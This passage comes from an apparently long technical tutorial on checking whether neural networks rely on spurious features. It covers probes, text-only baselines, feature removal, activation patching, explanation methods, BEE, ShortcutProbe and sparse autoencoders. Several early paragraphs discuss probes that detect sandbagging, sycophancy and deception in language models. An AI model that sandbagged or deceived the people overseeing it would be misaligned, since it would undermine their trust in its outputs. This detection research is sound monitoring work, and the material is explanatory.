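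Any deletion changes the activations, so if the auditor removes a suspicious sentence from each prompt, she should also try removing a random passage of the same length. If the probe's performance drops much more when she removes the suspicious sentence, that suggests the probe depends on that sentence in particular. But the sentence might also cause the behaviour, as an instruction to sandbag does. Removing it would then remove the behaviour as well as the cue, so she must check that the model still behaves as its label says.

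### Comparing with a classifier that reads only the text

An easier check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with no access to the model. For example, it could use counts of words, or of short sequences of words or letters. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's performance doesn't show that the probe detects more than keywords.

Wang and colleagues found that such classifiers mostly scored above 95% on harmful requests, close to the probes' 98% or more. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports similarly small gaps between a sycophancy probe and a word-count classifier. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03 on responses from the language model Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 on those from Llama.

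Probes have a clearer advantage when the wording doesn't give away the answer. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos's probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, depending on the model, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains probes to predict which capabilities a question calls for and tests them on 220 questions with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right about the misleading aspect 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only methods. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't show that probes in general are keyword detectors.

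A probe that scores the same as a classifier based on word counts may still be using different cues. Even if the probe scores higher, it may be using a surface cue that word counts miss, such as the order of the sentences, rather than detecting the intended property. A sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe on a prompt, because the model computes its activations from that text.

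The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and several baselines are more informative than one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal a text's authorship, uses four: letter sequences, word sequences, simple statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer. A probe that beats the last of these is using something the network has computed.

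### Testing on new data

A cue that predicts the label in one dataset often fails in another, so a sharp drop in a probe's performance on new data suggests that it may rely on such a cue. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to separate a set of forbidden questions from ordinary instructions. It scored 99.4% on new examples from the same sources, but detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another dataset. Since the harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were instructions, the probe may have learned to detect questions.

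Tsatsos's probes were trained on more carefully matched data, but they also did worse on new prompts. Their AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text-only classifier scored 0.640. The probes' lead over that classifier had been 0.15 to 0.20, and on new prompts it was 0.03 to 0.20. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of everyday instructions.

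The threshold did not transfer either. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set. An auditor who applies a probe to a new kind of data must therefore choose a new threshold, using labelled examples of that kind.

Gupta and colleagues wrote honest texts that resemble deceptive ones on the surface and tested two published deception probes on them. The probes raised false alarms. The researchers suggest that such probes may respond to things that often accompany deception, such as role-play, a villainous character or negative sentiment.

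Good results on a new topic are reassuring only if the spurious cue has changed too. *Rift* (2026) trains a deception probe on lies about one subject and tests it on lies about others, such as geography and science. The AUROC is 1.000 for all six pairs of subjects, even when the texts are matched for length. But the texts on every subject follow the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *Rift* acknowledges this and proposes the stricter test of training the probe on one form of deception and testing it on another.

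## Testing whether an encoded feature drives the prediction

Even if the auditor's probe passes all these checks and the layer encodes the tag, the knee model's predictions may not depend on the tag. To find out whether they do, she has to test what the rest of the network does with the activations she probed.

### Two models with one representation

Model A diagnoses from the gap and model B from the tag, yet the two can share every layer except the last. Let the second-to-last layer have two activations. The first, *h*₁, is +1 for a narrow gap and −1 for a normal one. The second, *h*₂, is +1 if the film has a tag and −1 if it doesn't. Each model's readout layer computes a score and predicts arthritis if the score is positive:

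$$\text{score}_A = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2, \qquad \text{score}_B = 0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2$$

The auditor trains a probe to predict the tag from *h*₁ and *h*₂. Both models have the same activations and tag labels, so she gets the same probe, with 100% accuracy, for each. A more expressive probe, more data or a control task would not distinguish the models, because the probe's training and testing don't depend on the readout weights. But adding a tag to an untagged film always changes model B's score and never changes model A's.

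She could train the probe on the score instead. Model A's score would predict the tag correctly on 82% of films, because the gap and the tag agree that often, and model B's score would predict it correctly on all of them. But the score determines the prediction, so she could have made this comparison without examining the network's internal representations.

At the readout layer, she can calculate the tag's effect from the weights. If the tag shifts the activations by a vector *a*, it shifts the score by *w* · *a*. Here *a* is (0, 2), so the score shifts by 0 in model A and by 2 in model B. Activations at an earlier layer pass through non-linear functions before they affect the score, so she usually has to change them and see how the score changes.

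### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made pairs of real networks that differ only in the last layer. They trained networks in the usual way, froze every layer but the last, and replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which each combination of label and spurious feature was equally common.

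On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The networks relied much less on the spurious feature afterwards, but the frozen layers produced the same activations, so any probe on them would have given the same result before and after.

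A network can also encode the core feature without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on two-part images like those of Murali and colleagues, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on their worst group. A logistic regression on the networks' activations still identified the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck.

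Retraining the readout does not remove the spurious feature from the representation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they measured what share of the image region it responds to lies on the patch. Retraining the readout of a ResNet-18 raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the average share only fell from 0.40 to 0.39.

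Le and colleagues also tried disconnecting the neurons that responded most to the patch (scores above 0.7). Without retraining, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Many of the other neurons responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others, so there was no separate set of patch neurons to disconnect.

### The angle between two probes

A tag direction that lies close to the direction for the diagnosis might seem more likely to influence it. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, turns this idea into a measurement. At each layer, Singh trains one probe for the task label, with weights *w_c*, and one for the spurious feature, with weights *w_s*. The measure, called CDRE, is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

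$$\mathrm{CDRE} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}$$

For *w_c* = (3, 1) and *w_s* = (1, 3), it is 6/10 = 0.6.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In one version of the training data, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In each version, the pattern held in 99% of the training examples. The accuracy gap in the table is accuracy on test reviews with the pattern minus accuracy on reviews without it.

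| Spurious feature | Model | Accuracy gap (points) | CDRE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 30.2 | 0.284 |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 37.4 | 0.225 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 14.0 | 0.007 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 11.5 | 0.009 |

Singh uses the speaker prefix as a negative control, a feature that is easy to decode but does limited harm because its direction is separate from the task's. However, Llama's scores with and without the prefix differ by 14 points. A model that did not use the prefix should score about the same either way, so the gap suggests that Llama relies on it even though CDRE is almost zero.

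In separate runs with 2,000 training reviews instead of 10,000, Llama's gap for the prefix was about 30 points, and its CDRE in the deep layers was between 0.09 and 0.15. Singh also tested word overlap, using sentence pairs in which high overlap predicted that one sentence followed from the other. Llama's CDRE for word overlap was in nearly the same range, but its gap was only 15 points. CDRE therefore separates capitals from the other two features but doesn't reliably rank the features by how much a model relies on them.

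The stronger evidence for CDRE is that it seemed to predict when a remedy would work. Singh added a training penalty that discourages the two directions from aligning. In both models, accuracy without the spurious pattern rose by 10.0 points for capitals and for word overlap, and fell by 0.2 points for the prefix. Such uniform gains are unusual and need replication. The main results come from a single random seed. An appendix adds three more seeds, with curves labelled "illustrative", but these cover the gaps and CDRE, not the penalty.

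CDRE also cannot distinguish models A and B. Both of its probes depend only on the shared representation, so the angle between the probes is the same for both models. Singh's fine-tuning changed the representation as well as the readout, so CDRE could track reliance to some extent. Retraining only the readout would change reliance without changing CDRE.

### Removing the feature

If a model uses the tag, deleting the information about it from the activations should change the model's answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed doing this with the probes themselves. They train a linear probe with weights *w* and subtract from each activation vector the part that lies along *w*:

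$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They then train a new probe on what remains, subtract its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they run the rest of the network on the altered activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. The table covers words that were visible in BERT's input. BERT predicted these with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

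| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy on visible words, so its final step apparently doesn't need it. Earlier layers may still have used the information, because removing it at one layer tests only the computation after that layer. When words were hidden and BERT had to guess them from context, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

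The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's representation, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

#### When removal takes too much

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features of the main task even when the feature it is meant to detect would be enough for perfect accuracy. The proof applies to probes that maximise the margin (the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example), as Elazar and colleagues' probes do.

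A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the auditor's films produce these activations, and the sign of the second one always reveals whether there is a tag:

| Gap | Tag | Activations | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Normal | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Normal | Yes | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Narrow | No | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

Probes with the weights (0, 1) and (1, 1) both classify every film correctly. The first uses only the tag and has a margin of 1. With the second, every film is about 1.41 from the boundary. The procedure selects the second probe because its margin is larger, even though it also uses the gap.

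Removing its direction turns the first two kinds of film into (0, 0). Model A reads only the first activation, so it has to guess on those films, which make up 82% of the total if the gap and tag agree as often as before. The auditor would wrongly conclude that model A relies on the tag. The random control would probably not expose the mistake, because random directions rarely remove so much of the gap.

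Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which the spurious feature took only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another. When the researchers removed information about negation words, its accuracy fell to chance in every dataset where negation and contradiction were correlated.

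Stopping the removal early can create the reliance on a spurious feature that the test is meant to detect. In a synthetic task where the spurious feature was sentence length, Kumar and colleagues stopped as soon as accuracy dropped. Changing the length then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal. They recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known to ignore the feature, which for the auditor would be model A.

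#### When removal takes too little

Attempts to remove a feature from a model's representations can fail. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cautions that directions associated with bias may persist after researchers project them out. A direction may also be useful for detecting a behaviour without being the part of the activations that produces it.

Tests on chat models in 2026 compared using a direction in the activations to detect a behaviour, to steer it by pushing activations along the direction, and to suppress it by projecting the direction out. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Removing a version corrected for the main way activations varied within each group lowered the rate by 17 points. In Llama-3, removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy, while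 removing a logistic-regression direction had no clear effect. All four directions could steer the behaviour, so steering a behaviour with a direction did not guarantee that removing the direction would reduce it.

One likely reason is that the averages also differ in properties that accompany the behaviour, such as formality or length. If the direction mainly reflects these properties, projecting it out barely changes the behaviour. So the auditor can't conclude from a failed removal that the model ignores the tag.

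Sometimes a model's prediction does depend partly on a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction a probe used to detect whether a statement is true changed a language model's answer on 18.1% of statements. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many, here 16,384. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers. Removing 16 that were aligned with the probe and also strongly influenced the output changed 12.1%.

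#### Redundant copies

A network may also store the same information in several places. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Each of the top ten features detected its name with an AUROC of 1.00.

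Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 on average, from a starting value of about 3.8. With fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. The top ten features belong to ten different names, so most of them are irrelevant to any given prompt, which makes this result less striking. Still, the model evidently had other sources for the name.

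Among the top ten features, removing the more selective ones tended to have less effect (correlation −0.56), though ten is a small sample. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still detected the names perfectly, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An auditor who has validated a probe's causal role on one kind of input therefore can't assume it holds on another, even if the probe stays accurate.

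### Pushing the activations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts removal with activation patching, which tests whether the information a probe identifies is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Patching can replace whole activations or shift them along a single direction. An experiment on AASIST, a network of about 298,000 parameters that distinguishes real speech from fake, shifted activations along two directions: the difference between the mean activations for fake and real clips, and the weight vector of a logistic-regression probe that was about 99% accurate.

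In one layer, pushing along the difference in means lowered the probability that AASIST assigned to "real" for real clips to 0.033. The probe separated the clips almost perfectly, but pushing equally hard along its weights left that probability at 0.997, about the same as the 0.999 after a push in a random direction.

In the earlier brightness example, the tag added 2 to the first activation only, but the probe's weights pointed along (1, −1) to cancel brightness. Suppose the network's readout adds the two activations. Pushing the activations along (1, −1) raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so the score doesn't change, but adding a real tag raises the score by 2. So when a push along the probe's direction leaves the score unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the feature.

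The result was less extreme in SSL-AASIST, a related network with a much larger speech encoder in front of a similar final stage. The table shows how strong a push was needed to change the verdict.

| Network and layer | Push | Difference in means | Probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, spectral branch | Real to fake | 2.12 | Never | Never |
| AASIST, temporal branch | Real to fake | 1.05 | 2.66 | Never |
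| AASIST, last representation | Real to fake | 0.68 | 1.31 | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Real to fake | 1.26 | 2.29 | Never |
| SSL-AASIST, temporal branch | Fake to real | 0.80 | Never | Never |

In three of the five tests, pushing along the probe's direction changed the verdict, but the push had to be about two to two and a half times as strong. In the last representation of SSL-AASIST, even random directions changed the verdict, so that test was uninformative. In SSL-AASIST's spectral branch, none of the directions had enough effect.

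The angle between the probe's direction and the difference in means would have been misleading. In AASIST's spectral branch, only the difference in means affected the output, yet the two directions were clearly related. Their cosine was 0.391, while random directions averaged about 0.09 and none of 200 reached 0.391.

How a probe is trained also affects whether it finds features that drive the prediction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if swapping its value between inputs hardly changes the output. It reports that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to pick out causally inert features.

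She should also push both ways. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a push with the wrong sign produced a measured effect of exactly zero even though the direction mattered, because the output function turns all negative values into zero.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can also produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those from ordinary inputs, and that these can trigger otherwise dormant mechanisms.

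For example, suppose a layer's first activation records the tag as +1 or −1, and its second is always 0. The readout uses only the second, so the tag can't affect the answer. The auditor takes an untagged film's activations, (−1, 0), and replaces the part along the direction (1, 1) with the same part of a tagged film's activations, (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The score rises from 0 to 1, which looks like reliance on the tag, but it rises only because the patch put a 1 in the second position, where real films always have 0. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers dispute how often such dormant pathways mislead patching experiments in practice.

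The auditor can measure how unusual a patched activation vector *a* is by its Mahalanobis distance from the activations for ordinary inputs:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the mean and *Σ* is the covariance matrix. With a single activation, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so a patched value of 8 has a distance of 3 if the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, flags patches with a distance above 2. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The auditor should check the threshold on ordinary films first, because typical distances grow with the number of activations, reaching about 10 with 100 independent activations.

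A random control shows how much of an effect comes merely from disrupting the model's activations. In the temporal branch of SSL-AASIST, replacing a clip's activations with those of a clip from the other class produced an effect of 0.895. Random activations with the same mean and spread produced an effect of 0.645, so most of the apparent effect came from the disruption.

The safest source for a patch is a tagged copy of the same film, because it differs from the original only in the tag. If the auditor replaced an entire layer through which all the information passes, the rest of the network would compute its answer for the tagged copy, and she would learn nothing more than she would by editing the film. Patching is useful when she replaces only part of a layer to locate the components through which the tag affects the prediction.

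### Varying how strongly the model encodes a feature

Researchers can also train many versions of a network that encode a feature more or less strongly, instead of altering a finished one. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for patients' age in models that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. Age is a difficult case because it is related to disease, so using it may be justified. Brown and colleagues count its use as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance.

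Their method has three steps:

1. They add a second output that predicts age and train it together with the diagnosis. Depending on a setting, the training encourages the shared layers to encode age or discourages them from doing so. With 25 settings and five random seeds, they get 125 models.
2. They freeze each model's shared layers and train a linear predictor of age on the activations. A smaller error means that the model encodes age more strongly.
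3. They measure how much each model's rates of correct detections and false alarms vary with age, and check whether this unfairness rises with the encoding of age.

In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The rank correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.224, so models that encoded age less tended to be slightly fairer. When the researchers selected the data to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they matched the ages, the correlation was 0.116 and not statistically significant.

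How strongly a model encoded age was, on its own, a weak indicator of unfairness. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the matched and the biased data that could all predict age to within about nine years, so a probe for age would have given the two groups similar scores. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age among the models trained on matched data, and by 47% among those trained on biased data.

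Unequal performance can have causes other than a shortcut. A skin-disease model encoded age, and its performance on acne varied greatly with age. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.177, just short of significance (*p* = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that something else probably caused most of the unfairness, such as acne looking different in older patients. The correlation in the original effusion data was −0.224, so the two cases differ less than the labels "shortcut" and "no shortcut" suggest.

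The test can miss a shortcut if the training settings don't change the encoding enough, or if some age groups are too small to measure unfairness well. It also detects only reliance that affects the chosen fairness measure. The test evaluates a way of training models rather than one finished network, so the engineer who receives only the finished knee model can't use it. It requires the training data and records of the patients' ages.

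## Finding a spurious feature that nobody has named

The engineer in the knee example doesn't know about the hospital tag, so she has no labelled films to train a probe for it and doesn't know what to erase or patch in the activations. She needs a method that starts from the trained model and produces a list of possible spurious features that includes the tag.

Explanation methods might reveal a spurious feature that nobody has named, because they show what influenced a model's answer, for example by highlighting the important parts of an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration in which such a method revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But they note that these methods have mostly succeeded with features that researchers already suspected. They designed an experiment to test whether the methods also help someone who doesn't suspect any feature.

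### Planting a signal

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks: estimating bone age from children's hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a signal (a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every film in the pre-puberty group. They used the spurious score to confirm that these "spurious models" relied on the signal and that "normal models" did not.

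They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. In the simplest version, a pixel's influence is the gradient, which is how fast the score for a class changes as the pixel changes.
- Concept activation starts from a concept that the user chooses. It trains a linear probe for that concept and calculates whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction would raise the score for a class.
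- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected the model's loss on a given image.

Three measures compare the explanations. The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's explanation of a tagged film with an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. A high value means the method works if the engineer happens to look at a tagged film.

The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an engineer sees only untagged films. It measures how similar the spurious model's explanations of those films are to a normal model's. Here a high value is bad, because nothing about the spurious model's explanations would alert her.

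The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of tagged films. A high value is again bad, because the method may then flag the tag in a model that doesn't use it. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the tag-only ideal.

The researchers measured the similarity between heat maps with an index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag from two of the four heat-map methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative contributions on the way back through the network.

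| Task | Heat map | Spurious model against tag-only ideal | Normal model against tag-only ideal | Spurious against normal model, untagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
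| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag in the spurious models, but they highlighted it almost as much in models that ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps were closer to an ideal map that highlights only the tag in the normal model than in the spurious one. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it.

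On untagged images, the gradient maps of the two models were only weakly similar. But the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, and even if she had one, a different pattern over the bones would not lead her to suspect a tag.

The assumption that she sees only untagged films is harsh, because anyone who browses the training data will find the tags if a whole class carries them. So the false alarms are the more serious problem. With the blurred background, the heat maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

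Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. They also tested concepts that a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and the finger joints, using images that a radiologist had labelled. On these concepts, there was no statistically significant difference between the spurious and normal models. The method depends on a supervised probe, so it can only test concepts for which somebody has collected examples.

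Training-point ranking had a similar limitation because the engineer had to choose a tagged film to ask about. If she did, the most influential training images also had tags.

### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

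| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the spurious model a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only its predictions. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. People who saw influential training images gave both models a 3, so the images did not help them tell the models apart. Only the group that had both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejecting the spurious model.

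The study covers only images and a few explanation methods, so other methods could do better. One method that Adebayo and colleagues discuss cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. They expect it could find a tag but not a blur, because a blur doesn't form a segment of its own.

### Suspects from the data

Later researchers have tried to generate the list of candidate spurious features automatically. Păduraru and colleagues describe two methods that examine the training data. SpLiCE breaks each image down into concepts expressed in words and looks for concepts that are common in one class and rare in the others. The second, Lg, uses a language model to propose concepts from image captions and then scores how specific each one is to a class.

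These methods don't examine the classifier, so they can't show which correlations it learned. They can also miss a rare concept, because averaging over a large dataset hides it. B2T does examine the classifier's behaviour, but it needs mistakes to search through.

Networks that predict named concepts first, like those in Konforti and colleagues' study of error slices, are easier to inspect, but this design can lower accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points. The concept detectors can also learn shortcuts; for example, a detector for "narrowed gap" might respond to the tag.

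### BEE: reading the classifier's weights

Păduraru and colleagues' own method, BEE, looks for suspects in the weights of the classifier. It requires a model *M*, such as CLIP, that turns both images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of firemen lies near the word "firemen". The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a linear classifier on top of *M*'s image vectors. The starting weights for each class *k* are the vector for the class's name, $w_k^0 = M(\text{name}_k)$.
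2. Train these weights on the labelled images while keeping *M* fixed. The weights for "fire truck" can then move towards anything that helps to identify fire trucks in the training data, including firemen.
3. Collect candidate concepts. A captioning model describes the images, and a program extracts key phrases from the captions.
4. Remove every phrase that is related to a class, using a language model and a dictionary of word relations. "Firemen" stays on the list because it is not one of the classes.
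5. Rank the remaining concepts for each class by comparing their text vectors with the trained weights $w_k^*$.

The score of concept $c_i$ for class *k* is

$$s_{k,i}^{+} = w_k^{*} \cdot M(c_i) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*} \cdot M(c_i)$$

Subtracting the lowest similarity removes concepts that are about equally close to every class. The table gives invented similarities for three classes.

| Concept | Fire truck | Peafowl | Lobster | Score for "fire truck" |
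|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Street | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Garden | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 |

BEE then sorts the concepts by score and draws a straight line from the highest score to the lowest. It keeps the concepts up to the point where the curve of scores falls furthest below that line.

BEE resembles the auditor's calculation of *w* · *a* at the readout layer, where *a* is the shift that the tag causes in the activations. She would normally estimate *a* from films with and without the tag, but BEE uses the text vector for a concept instead, so nobody has to label images for it. This substitution works less well the more the vector for a word such as "firemen" differs from the change that real firemen make to an image's vector.

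This also explains why BEE works without counterexamples. If every fireman in the training data stands next to a fire truck, the classifier makes no mistakes that would reveal its reliance on firemen. But training can still move the weights towards firemen, and BEE can detect that shift from the weights.

#### Testing the suspects

BEE's list for ImageNet linked firemen to fire trucks. That link led to the test in which adding firemen to generated pictures of a peafowl cut recognition of the bird from 100% to 5.3%. A smaller test with another image generator used 20 pictures of a peafowl alone and 20 with a firefighter. Recognition fell from 100% to 50%, and all the misclassified pictures were labeled "fire truck".

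Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the original pictures with firemen. A ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of them and a newer network, Swin-B, in 81.5%, although both had scored 100% on the peafowl alone. Some of the drop may be because the pictures have several subjects. But these networks didn't start from CLIP's vectors, which suggests that the association comes at least partly from the ImageNet photographs.

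The ranking can't show whether an association comes from CLIP or from training on ImageNet. CLIP probably places "firemen" near "fire truck" before any training on ImageNet, and the score uses the final weights rather than their change during training. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE doesn't separate the two sources. The distinction matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what the finished classifier uses.

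The firemen test and the two similar ones that the researchers report in detail are selected cases, so they don't show how many of BEE's suspects are real. In a broader test, the researchers retrained the classifier on the Waterbirds data without counterexamples, adding a penalty for weights that were closer to a listed concept for one class than for the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% with BEE's concepts, compared with 50.4% with Lg's concepts and 46.6% with random unrelated concepts. But on celebrity portraits, BEE's concepts raised it only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

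BEE also found that the phrase "chest examination" was a cue for the label "no finding" in written reports on chest X-rays. This is probably because reports on healthy patients often mention the examination, while other reports name the disease. Adding the phrase to every report made the classifier recognise 2.1% more of the healthy cases and 2.2% fewer of the others, so it missed slightly more disease.

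#### Using BEE on the knee model

The engineer's ResNet-50 has no matching text model, so she can't compare its weights with words. She could train a new classifier on a medical image-and-text model's vectors for the same films, then use BEE to find what that classifier had learned. She would still have to test the ResNet-50 by editing films.

She would also need "tag" to be on the list of concepts. Like B2T, BEE can't find a feature that the captions leave out. With BEE, nobody has to suspect the tag, but some program still has to name it.

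### ShortcutProbe: directions without names

*ShortcutProbe* searches for spurious features without using words. It starts with images from different classes that the network gives the same label. Suppose the network labels some landbirds "waterbird". Whatever these images share with images of real waterbirds, such as water in the background, may be a shortcut.

The method looks for a small set of directions in the activations that could explain the shared answer. If the directions are the columns of a matrix *A*, the part of an activation vector *v* that lies along them is

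$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

The method adjusts *A* until the readout layer gives the shared answer from *s* alone, while a penalty keeps *s* close to *v*. It then retrains the readout layer to classify the full activations correctly but to do badly on *s*.

On chest X-rays, this raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. But much of the gain may have come from retraining the last layer on new data, since a simpler method that did so without looking for shortcuts reached 72.7%. On celebrity portraits, the difference between the two methods was larger, at 83.4% against 72.2%. Even random directions helped somewhat, so an improvement doesn't prove that the method found the features the network was using.

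*ShortcutProbe* also needs held-out images that the network misclassifies, or that are at least hard for it to classify. On Waterbirds, training images gave little improvement because the network already classified most of them correctly. A misclassified image may also share legitimate features with the other class, as when a landbird looks like a gull. The method produces unnamed directions, so the engineer would have to guess what each one represents from the films that score highest along it.

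### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also finds directions without labels, but it tries to make each one interpretable. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. From an activation vector *a*, the autoencoder computes a list of coefficients *c*, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild the vector from learned features $f_i$:

$$c = h(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_i c_i f_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

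Here *h* is a simple function that sets many coefficients to zero. Training makes $\hat a$ as close to *a* as possible while keeping few coefficients active. There are more features than activations, so in the best case each feature stands for one recognisable property.

An engineer could apply this to the knee model by comparing arthritic and healthy films and listing the features whose average coefficients differ most, using the diagnoses as the only labels. She would then look at the films on which each feature is most active. If the films for one feature all had a tag, she would have discovered the tag without having suspected it beforehand. To remove that feature, she would set its coefficient to zero, which subtracts $c_i f_i$ from the activations.

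#### Removing a feature

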